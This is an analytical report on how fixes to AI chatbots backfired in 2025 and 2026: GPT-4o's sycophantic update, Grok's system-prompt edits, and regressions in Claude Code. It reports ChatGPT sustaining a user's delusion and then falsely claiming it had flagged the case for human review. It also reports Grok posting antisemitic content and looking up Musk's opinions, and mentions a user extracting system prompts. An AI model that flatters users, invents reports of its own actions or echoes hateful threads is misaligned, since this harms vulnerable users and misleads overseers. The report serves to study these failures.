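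OpenAI's managers had good scores and satisfied test users, but the update felt wrong to experienced colleagues. They launched it because of the users' response. The company has since promised to let such impressions block a release. Delaying the update until someone had worked out why it felt wrong would have done little harm, since it fixed nothing urgent.

### The Sunday-night prompt edit

OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but a user known as Pliny the Liberator, who specialises in tricking chatbots into ignoring their restrictions, extracted the versions from before and after the emergency edit. Simon Willison set them side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt instructed ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone over the conversation and "try to match the user’s vibe". The new one instructed it to be warm but honest,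 to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

OpenAI later confirmed that the system prompt's line about matching the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers noted that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The line had looked like the explanation, and Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, encouraged that reading when he wrote on X that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found an antidote. The edit to the prompt was a stopgap until the rollback was complete. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also stressed that the update had changed the model itself and not only its instructions.

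The comparison therefore shows how OpenAI tried to repair the fault but not what caused it, because an instruction can suppress a habit whatever its origin. The old line may still have contributed, since an instruction that did no harm with the previous model could have encouraged one that was already inclined to flatter. Testing this would have required running HH on the same questions with and without the line. OpenAI has released no such test, and outsiders could no longer run one once the company withdrew the model.

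The edit was also a limited fix. Jang said that system prompts are too blunt to control subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully, and that OpenAI relied more on training for this. She said that an earlier attempt to reduce *hallucinations* (false statements that a model presents as fact) had overcorrected, making the company's models hedge compulsively and answer less clearly.

### Whether the rollback cured the problem

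The earliest public checks were informal. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the question philosophically, then said there is no evidence that any human is literally divine. The answer was sensible, if rather accommodating, but a single question can't show much about a chatbot whose answers vary from day to day.

In a post on May 8, Adler asked whether ChatGPT was actually fixed, and there is good reason to doubt that it was. OpenAI had returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too. Altman had indicated this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further.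 In its posts, OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced", which was probably true compared with HH.

The unusual conversations had also begun before HH existed. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company first learned of the new behaviour from these messages.

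The best-documented case from after the rollback is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health* (2025) reports that he spent three weeks in May under the delusion that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler analyses the transcripts, which run to over a million words, with Brooks's permission. He reports that ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. It urged him to warn the National Security Agency, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and treated signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

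ChatGPT showed the same readiness to please in a different form at the end of the episode. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. It replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. When he doubted this, it assured him that it had raised an alarm manually. Some hours later he asked for a status report, and it said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident. ChatGPT had invented all of this, since it could not request a review or see whether any automatic system had raised a flag, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email.

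Brooks then wrote to the company's support staff, describing severe psychological effects and offering the transcripts. After an automated exchange, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. He protested that his report was not about personality settings, and a second reply gave general advice on hallucinations and suggested using the thumbs-down button. Even after what had happened in April, OpenAI was still relying on users to mark bad answers, although a person with a delusion is likely to approve of answers that reinforce it.

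HH can't have caused the conversations in May, because OpenAI had withdrawn it by then. The rollback left users with a chatbot that could sustain a serious delusion for weeks, but one extreme case doesn't show how common such conversations were, or that the rollback made no difference. HH might have drawn Brooks in faster, or drawn in many more people. The length of the exchange probably mattered too, since OpenAI acknowledged later in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A fair comparison would replay the same opening messages many times on HH, on GG and on an older version, which nobody outside OpenAI could do.

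The same timing limits what anyone can blame on the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. They describe such harm as continuing through the spring and summer of 2025, but HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, was in general use for about four days. Most of these cases, and most of the lawsuits that followed, therefore concern a wider problem than HH.

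In the month after the rollback, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford tested a range of models from different companies and found sycophancy in all of them, according to VentureBeat. The public outcry had faded by then, but that was weak evidence that the problem had been fixed. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, said people were discussing GPT-4o because it was so bad at being a sycophant. Users would post fewer screenshots of a chatbot that flattered them more skilfully. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate users.

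### How far to trust OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI has not published a final version of its early assessment, and people at the company have given several explanations. McLaughlin first pointed to the system message. In its April 29 post, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, and in its May 2 post it blamed a combination of changes. The employees who spoke to the Times were more definite. They said teams reviewed what had gone into HH on the Monday after its release and found that the cause was training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

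These versions overlap, and it is normal for investigators to revise their explanation in the first week. But whether the cause was one change or a combination affects what testing could have caught. If the thumbs-up signal did nearly all the damage, testing that change alone with a good measure of sycophancy would have revealed the problem. If the harm appeared only when several changes were combined, OpenAI could have tested each one perfectly and still missed it. OpenAI said that each change looked beneficial individually, but this doesn't settle the question, because the company had no launch test for sycophancy and a change that was already making the model more flattering could have looked beneficial too.

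It is also not certain that the thumbs-up signal was new. The second post presents it as an addition in this update, which surprised Willison because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. The first post, however, describes teaching models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of the company's usual method. If earlier updates had used the ratings in some other way, the ratings might also explain why GG was sycophantic. Otherwise, GG's flattery must have had another source, and OpenAI's explanation covers only the increase between March and April.

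Independent research gives the explanation moderate support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who worked at Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, checked three public collections of human judgements for a preference for agreeable answers. For each collection, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which people preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathers judgements from people in five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. People do not seem to reward flattery strongly in every setting.

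The details fit OpenAI's account better than the averages do. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's ratings, because its voters are real users judging answers to their own questions. When those users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap rose to 23.4 points, while in Community Alignment it was slightly negative. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was also about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones. Lambert had suggested in May 2025 that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, and ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings work this way. OpenAI said that people had recently begun to use ChatGPT far more for deeply personal advice, so a reward based on their ratings would have been least reliable on the subjects where flattery could do the most harm.

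In the same research, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Long, impersonal text in the same position lowered the rate slightly, so length alone didn't cause the increase. This makes memory a more plausible contributor than OpenAI's cautious wording implies. But a profile inserted by researchers isn't the same as ChatGPT's memory feature, and none of the three collections of judgements contained ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

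OpenAI is probably right that user ratings pushed GPT-4o towards flattery. Its account is embarrassing to the company, its employees independently told reporters much the same, and research on similar data shows a bias that would encourage flattery. The evidence that memory contributed is weaker, and there is almost no public evidence about fresher data. OpenAI could separate these causes with an ablation, training copies of the model that each leave out one of the changes and giving every copy the same test for sycophancy, along with HH and GG. If removing the thumbs-up signal brought the score back to GG's level, that signal was responsible, but if removing any one of several changes had the same effect, the combination was responsible. The company may have done something like this on the Monday when its teams identified a cause, but it has published no results, and nobody else has the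 training data.

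## Prompt edits with a public record: Grok in 2025

System prompts are easier to study than the reward signals behind the GPT-4o update, which nobody outside OpenAI can inspect. Companies write system prompts in ordinary English, and xAI's have been unusually visible. In early 2025 users could get Grok to display its instructions, and after May xAI posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders could therefore read an edit and see how Grok's posts on X changed in the same week. However, the public record is missing at least one of the instructions that xAI blamed for the worst failure of the year.

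### February: an instruction to ignore Musk's critics

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and users soon posted answers that embarrassed the company. When they asked who deserved the death penalty, Grok named Donald Trump or Musk. When they asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it named Musk again. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI dealt with the death-penalty answers by adding a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases. It promised a permanent fix once it had found the root cause.

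A few days later users found another addition, which instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation and that Musk, the company's owner, was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The Decoder adds that the company's reviewers reportedly missed the line before a larger update went out, so xAI seems to have had a review step.

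The February edit counts as a fix because someone added it to stop answers they considered a problem. It led to public accusations of censorship. People objected to Grok doing exactly what the instruction required, so a search for side effects would not have found the problem.

Babuschkin thought the quick reversal showed the value of letting users see the prompts. But by April 13, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump when asked who spread the most misinformation, and replied that the biggest spreader was hard to identify. The Decoder got this answer from both Grok 2 and Grok 3, even after rephrasing the question, and inferred that xAI had changed the behaviour deliberately. That is plausible, but it's impossible to tell from the answers alone whether xAI used a prompt, training or something else.

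### May: an edit with no known purpose

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X, which replies when users tag it in a post. People who asked about a wrestling match or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that CNBC reproduced the replies.

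xAI said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but its statement did not quote the instruction. Grok's own explanations were little help. It told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, according to SpaceDaily, and it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. The replies about television and wrestling are better evidence. They suggest an instruction about one subject whose author hadn't limited when it applied.

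The May edit doesn't count as a fix on present evidence, because nobody has identified a complaint it was meant to address. Whoever made it may have disliked Grok's earlier answers about South Africa, but xAI has not explained the motive.

In the same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, which it attributed to "mainstream sources". xAI blamed this on an unauthorised modification too. Another possible cause is a prompt update about two months before July, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reports warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. A model that applies this instruction to every subject could cast doubt on even well-documented facts such as the Holocaust death toll. The dates are too vague to show whether the instruction was in force when Grok wrote the reply.

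xAI responded by publishing its prompts, promising extra checks on changes to them and setting up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

### June and early July: a fix that Musk promised in public

Musk's statements made the purpose of the next edit obvious. In June he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On June 21 he asked X users to post "politically incorrect" facts that xAI could use in training. Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke doesn't exist and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", but did not say how.

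Over the next few days xAI edited the prompt to tell Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that the claims were well substantiated. Reports differ on whether this happened on Sunday, July 6, or Monday, July 7. The instruction to assume bias was stronger than the earlier warning, which had only told Grok not to trust mainstream media automatically.

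These July lines are the clearest fix in the sequence, whether or not Musk's complaint was justified. Grok's answers also moved in the direction he wanted. Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. On June 21 it had described a slur against disabled people as largely unacceptable in mainstream settings. After the update it called the word "acceptable" on X outside harassment or abuse, according to *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Grok Criticised for Antisemitism Rhetoric and Disability Slur* (Jackson, 2025).

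It isn't certain that the new lines caused all of this. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a user who noticed that the published prompt had not changed when the answer about Democrats appeared, and suspected that the sources found by Grok's search were the cause. But the published prompt may have been out of date, because xAI updated the GitHub copy by hand, a process that Willison (2025) called inadequate in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

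### July 8

The antisemitic posts arose from a quarrel about Texas floods that had killed children at a Christian summer camp. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, had called the children "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it wrongly gave her that name and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. Another user asked which twentieth-century figure was best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. When asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

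Users told Grok that it had identified the wrong woman. CBS News reported that Grok admitted the error several times and then went on making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress later wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI noticed the posts on the morning of July 8 and disabled the account's replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. That day it also deleted the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt but kept the one about media bias.

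Many of the worst screenshots came from people trying to provoke Grok. thezvi warns that a message to Grok could contain instructions that a screenshot doesn't show, so some replies were probably more contrived than they appear. Grok also did not produce propaganda in every conversation. It still told some users that Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service had cost lives, and when a Jewish user asked, it said that it opposed genocidal "solutions". The private version of Grok, which people use outside X's public threads, behaved normally according to all the reports thezvi had seen.

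### How a rule about tone could produce praise for Hitler

xAI published its explanation on the night of July 11 to 12. A change to the software around the model had gone live at about 11 p.m. on July 7 and restored a set of obsolete instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. *Groks instructies* reproduces all eleven. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. Others told Grok to be "maximally based", internet slang for stating one's views without caring who objects, and to be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority.

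xAI then ran ablations and blamed these three:

- Grok should speak bluntly and not worry about offending "politically correct" people.
- It should work out the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering and match them in its reply.
- It should write as a human would and be engaging, without repeating what the post had already said.

Two of the three instructions are ordinary style advice, and would probably have made Grok more pleasant to read in a thread about baseball. xAI said that in some circumstances they led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to reinforce any leanings users had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

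The model's input helps explain why. When a user tags Grok, the software combines the instructions with the user's post and the thread above it, and the model writes a reply that fits all of this. If the thread contains an antisemitic joke, the rule about tone favours a reply in the same spirit. The rule against repetition means that Grok can't just restate the joke, so it has to add something, and the easiest addition is a more extreme remark of the same kind. The line about offending people removes a reason to hold back. If someone answers Grok's reply, that reply becomes part of the thread whose tone Grok has to match next time.

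The same instructions also required Grok to be truth-seeking and neutral, but these general aims don't specify how to respond in a hateful thread. The rule about tone applied directly to every post. xAI had apparently not set an order of priority between them, and in hostile threads Grok seems to have followed the more concrete rule about tone.

This account explains why Grok could admit its mistake about Steinberg and carry on, since the earlier insults were still in the thread. It also explains why Grok's views varied with the person asking, and why the private version, which had no public thread to imitate, was unaffected. It fits less well with Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), which reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references that no user had prompted.

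### Other candidate causes

The published line about politically incorrect claims was the obvious suspected cause, because xAI had added it just before the posts and deleted it on the day they appeared. But a reply from before the worst posts complicates both explanations. On Saturday, July 5, according to Fast Company (2025), a user asked Grok what a person would notice about films "once you know", and it listed anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity. When another user asked whether a particular group was behind such themes, Grok pointed to Jewish executives. The technology site Gizmodo was already reporting on the strange answers on Sunday, according to the Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*.

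So Grok was repeating an antisemitic trope at least a day before xAI says the obsolete instructions returned, and probably before the published edit as well. In June, it had called claims that Jews control the media antisemitic. Its behaviour had changed by July 5, most likely because of the update Musk announced on July 4. The table shows Grok's behaviour alongside the instructions in force, with all times in Pacific time.

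| July 2025 | "Politically incorrect" line | Obsolete instructions, by xAI's account | Grok's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 5 | Probably absent | Absent | Blamed Jewish executives for "subversive" themes in films |
| July 6 or 7, until 11 p.m. on July 7 | Present | Absent | Gave more right-wing political answers |
| 11 p.m. on July 7 to 3:13 p.m. on July 8 | Present | Present | Praised Hitler |
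| Mid-July, with the new model Grok 4 | Present, with stricter wording | Removed | Searched for Musk's opinions and gave "MechaHitler" as its surname |

Grok's behaviour became far worse when the obsolete instructions returned, which supports xAI's explanation. But those instructions were never in use without the published line, so the dates can't show whether they would have been enough by themselves. Perhaps both were necessary. If so, removing one of the three lines that xAI blamed would have stopped the posts, and so would removing the published line. An engineer who tested only the restored instructions would then have found some of the causes but missed the published line.

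xAI could have checked this in its ablations, but its statement doesn't mention the published line. Nor does it give the number of trials, the questions or the rate of bad answers with each instruction removed. It even quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context" that doesn't appear in its own list, though this may be a loose paraphrase.

thezvi doubted that the published line could have caused the posts alone and was confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had such an effect. xAI seems to have agreed that the line was safe, because it soon brought the permission back. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the revised version, which required empirical evidence "rather than anecdotal claims". The qualification looks like a response to what had happened, since remarks about surnames in left-wing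 activism are exactly the kind of anecdotal claim that it rules out.

Another possible cause is an edit that attracted less attention. According to an observer quoted by thezvi, a much larger change two days before the Hitler posts removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. Users told CBS News that Grok appeared to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. Removing a warning about unreliable posts would make that more likely, and telling Grok to match the tone of those posts would make the result worse.

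Some people suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. Musk had asked for politically incorrect training material two weeks before the July 4 announcement, and thezvi treated further training as the default explanation, with the prompt changes as a contributing factor. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying model. The private version behaved well, which supports xAI's account unless the X account was running a separately trained copy.

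Musk gave two different explanations. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. This broadly agrees with xAI's account, but puts more blame on users and less on the instructions that made Grok follow them. On July 12, the day xAI gave its explanation, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, the large general model on which xAI builds Grok. Maginative (2025) reproduces the post, in which he also complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a left-wing chatbot and MechaHitler.

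That can be only partly reconciled with a statement that the underlying model was not the cause. The model must have learned the meme about surnames and the case for Hitler somewhere, and Czopek quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, as saying that xAI trained Grok partly on X posts. The instructions may have determined when Grok produced that material.

xAI's explanation is probably right about what set off the worst posts. It is incomplete as an account of the whole week, because it can't explain the reply of July 5.

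### Replaying the old prompts

The New York Times measured how the edits had changed Grok's politics by replaying xAI's old prompts. Its reporters supplied the prompts through the API and asked Grok 41 questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, as The Decoder describes. They collected thousands of answers, according to WBUR (2025), which makes it less likely that the shifts were due to chance.

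By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025). This leaves around six unchanged.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents, although several studies support the opposite conclusion. Musk had complained in June about Grok's answer on this subject, so the edit had the effect he wanted.

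An update just after the Hitler posts also moved Grok's answers markedly to the left, and another moved them back within days, according to Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. On July 8, Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite". On July 11, after xAI told it not to trust mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two. Quick shifts in both directions are stronger evidence that the prompts influenced the answers than a steady drift would be, because a gradual change in the model could not easily produce them.

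The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which lacks these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the slant of the public version on X must have come largely from its prompt. "Neutral" is relative here, since eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) notes that in most studies the leading chatbots lean left.

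None of the reports explains why a third of the answers moved the wrong way from Musk's point of view. Perhaps instructions to distrust the media and speak bluntly don't imply a consistent ideology. Following them might make a model's answers more sceptical of government spending and also more outspoken about discrimination. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok was "not that easy to control" and still criticised Musk every day.

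A single answer was easier to control. When Grok called misinformation and disinformation the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the response idiotic and said he would fix it by morning. Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a subject Musk often comments on. An edit aimed at one question can succeed within hours while its effect on thousands of others remains unknown. The replay test measured the effect on 41 of those other questions.

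The test can't establish what happened on July 8, because the survey questions weren't part of a hostile thread that Grok could match. A replay of the published prompts would also have left out the line about offending politically correct people, which is missing from xAI's published history. Repeating the test for July 8 would require the original threads, the search results Grok received and the complete restored instructions.

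### Grok 4 and the next repairs

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the Hitler posts, and users found new problems within two days. When Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder reports similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for a question about the best type of mango. The phrasing mattered as well. When the question was whom "one" should support, Grok consulted a range of sources and set out arguments for each side.

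The published prompt did not instruct Grok to consult Musk. xAI later said that Grok had reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. This matches Willison's guess. The searches were therefore probably not a side effect of any particular edit, although they looked like one to users who had just watched xAI move Grok closer to Musk's politics.

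The other problem resulted directly from the July 8 incident. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the joke that it was called MechaHitler. xAI had removed the obsolete instructions by then, but it couldn't remove the articles and posts about the behaviour they had caused, and a chatbot that searches the web can find and repeat its own past failures.

xAI treated both problems with prompt edits, which Willison (2025), in *xAI*, compared in the GitHub record. For questions about opinion, it told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about Grok itself, it ruled out third-party sources and told the model to avoid searching. It later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction, which suggests that users had got round the first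 version simply by requesting a search.

These edits were also narrow, and they fit poorly with others from the same days. xAI wanted Grok to presume that media and X users were biased, but also to search for sources representing all parties on controversial subjects. It had also told Grok that it could ignore a user's required format when a political question seemed designed to force a partisan answer. That rule looks well suited to Willison's one-word question. But it could also lead a model to avoid a fair but blunt question, and xAI published no tests of how often this happened.

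Some alarming Grok instructions were unrelated to fixes. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website revealed the prompts for several optional characters, including one that xAI had deliberately written to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as the existence of a secret global cabal.

xAI itself did not regard a prompt edit as a complete cure for the searches. On July 13 it wrote in the prompt file that deferring to Musk's public statements was not the desired policy for a "truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. It had made much the same promise in February about the death-penalty answers, when it added a line to the prompt and left the cause for later.

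## Investigations that isolated the cause: Claude Code and ChatGPT's goblins in 2026

xAI said it had run ablations on Grok's instructions but published no figures from them. In April 2026 two other companies published investigations that included measurements. On April 23 Anthropic explained why Claude Code had got worse over the previous weeks, and on April 29 OpenAI explained why its models kept mentioning goblins.

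Anthropic investigated three fixes that backfired. The goblin case began with a feature, an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, rather than a fix. It is relevant here because training meant only for that personality also changed answers when it was not selected, and because OpenAI then patched a newer model with a written instruction.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code works in a loop. It reads a programmer's files, reasons about what to do, edits a file or runs a command, then reasons again using the result. Each file read, edit or command is a *tool call*, and a long job can take hundreds. The three changes affected how much Claude reasoned, how much of its earlier reasoning it could still access, and how much it could write between tool calls.

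| Change | In force (2026) | Intended benefit | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort as the default, instead of high | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter delays | Claude seemed less intelligent | Anthropic restored the higher default |
| Clearing of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | A faster, cheaper return to old sessions | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | Anthropic corrected the code |
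| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Less verbose answers | Claude wrote worse code | Anthropic deleted the line |

Anthropic had released its model Opus 4.6 in February with effort set to high. The long reasoning sometimes made Claude Code seem frozen, and it used up users' allowance. In Anthropic's own tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort. The company therefore knew that changing the default would make the model slightly less intelligent, but it misjudged how much its customers would mind, which more tests of the same kind would not have shown.

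Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, defended the choice in early April on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He called the new setting a sweet spot for most users and noted that a dialog had announced it and let people opt out. One programmer replied that they hadn't known about the change until the quality "nosedived", and that they had spent perhaps a day putting things right.

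### The clearing bug, turn by turn

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so Claude Code resends the whole conversation with every message, including Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic stores a processed copy of the conversation, called a *prompt cache*, so it only has to process what is new. If the user leaves for more than an hour, the stored copy expires and the model has to process everything again. In a reply to the Hacker News user 6keZbCECT2uB, Cherny gave the extreme example of a conversation with 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). A single message after such a break would use up a significant part of the customer's limit.

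Anthropic's fix was to drop old reasoning at that moment. The stored copy was already gone, so shortening the conversation lost no savings. The software was supposed to do this once and then keep all new reasoning as usual.

Suppose a programmer worked with Claude for three turns and then took a two-hour lunch break. Claude produced three blocks of reasoning before the break. After it, the software would send an instruction to keep only the most recent block, and because of the bug, it would repeat that instruction on every later turn.

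| Turn | Earlier reasoning Claude should have seen | Earlier reasoning it saw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (before lunch) | R1, R2 | R1, R2 |
| 4 (after lunch) | R3 | R3 |
| 5 | R3, R4 | R4 |
| 6 | R3, R4, R5 | R5 |
| 7 | R3, R4, R5, R6 | R6 |

Turn 4 was correct, so a test that sent one message after a break would have passed. From turn 5, the loss of reasoning grew. The conversation still contained Claude's edits and commands but no longer its reasons for them. If Claude had decided on turn 4 to leave a file alone because another program depended on it, by turn 6 it would have had no record of that decision and might have edited the file. Sending a message during a tool call made this worse, because the message counted as a new turn and removed reasoning from the job in progress.

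The bug also interfered with the cache, which only helps when the beginning of a request matches the stored copy. The software removed another block each time, so the match kept failing and the model had to process more of the conversation again. The change was meant to save users' allowance, but Anthropic believes this reprocessing is why some customers reported reaching their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

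Another possible cause of the usage problem is a shorter cache time. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a commentary on a programming blog, describes how a user, Sean Swanson, analysed 119,866 requests. He found that from March 6 Claude Code stored most cached material for five minutes instead of an hour, and an Anthropic employee confirmed that this was deliberate. After the post-mortem appeared, the blog concluded that the clearing bug was the real explanation. But Anthropic shipped the bug 20 days after the change Swanson measured, so the bug can't have caused that change. The bug and the shorter cache time may both have used up people's allowances.

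### Why it looked like one vague decline

Each change affected different people at different times. A programmer who had manually selected high effort and always finished a job in one sitting would have noticed nothing until April 16. Someone who kept the default settings and often returned to old sessions would have seen Claude get worse on March 4 and again on March 26, recover by April 10, and then get worse again.

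Users comparing their experiences disagreed about when the trouble had begun and what it looked like. In *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, StanAngeloff passed on a complaint about February but dated their own difficulties to around mid-March. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions and that users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response. LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre as noting that about seven weeks passed between the first change and the post-mortem.

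Neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' own use of Claude Code reproduced the faults at first. Many employees used an internal version for trying out new features instead of the one customers had. An experiment with message queues that ran only inside the company made the clearing bug harder to reproduce. So did a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public version missed it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the display change protected most customers too. If it did, the bug accounts for fewer complaints than its place in the post-mortem suggests.

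The faulty code had also passed several human and automated reviews, and tests of both the individual parts and the whole program. Idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case, are normal for some customers. Willison counted 11 sessions he had left open for an hour or more, after closing dozens of others, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

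Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to the related code repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic hasn't published how often the reviewer flags harmless changes.

### Finding a 3% drop

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which Anthropic says makes it smarter on hard problems. To shorten its output, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Staff had tested the change for several weeks, and none of the evaluations they ran showed a regression.

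During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the word limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic deleted the line immediately.

A drop of this size is easy to miss because a model's results vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose Claude solves 60% of programming tasks with one prompt and 57% with another. With n separate attempts for each prompt, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if

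1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / n + 0.57 × 0.43 / n) < 0.03,

which requires about 2,070 attempts per prompt. Even then, a real drop of three points would pass the threshold only about half the time. Running both prompts on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but published experiments are often far smaller. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ways of giving a programming assistant background information about a project. With 288 evaluated runs on 17 tasks, it could only show that any effect on correctness was smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points.

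Independent monitoring had the same limitation. Marginlab runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a single day's result has to move by about 13.8% to be significant, compared with 4.8% for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3% for 1,400 tasks. The word limit lasted four days, or about 200 tasks, so by the same arithmetic only a drop of about 7% or more would have been significant. The tracker would probably have missed the clearing bug because benchmark tasks don't normally sit idle partway through.

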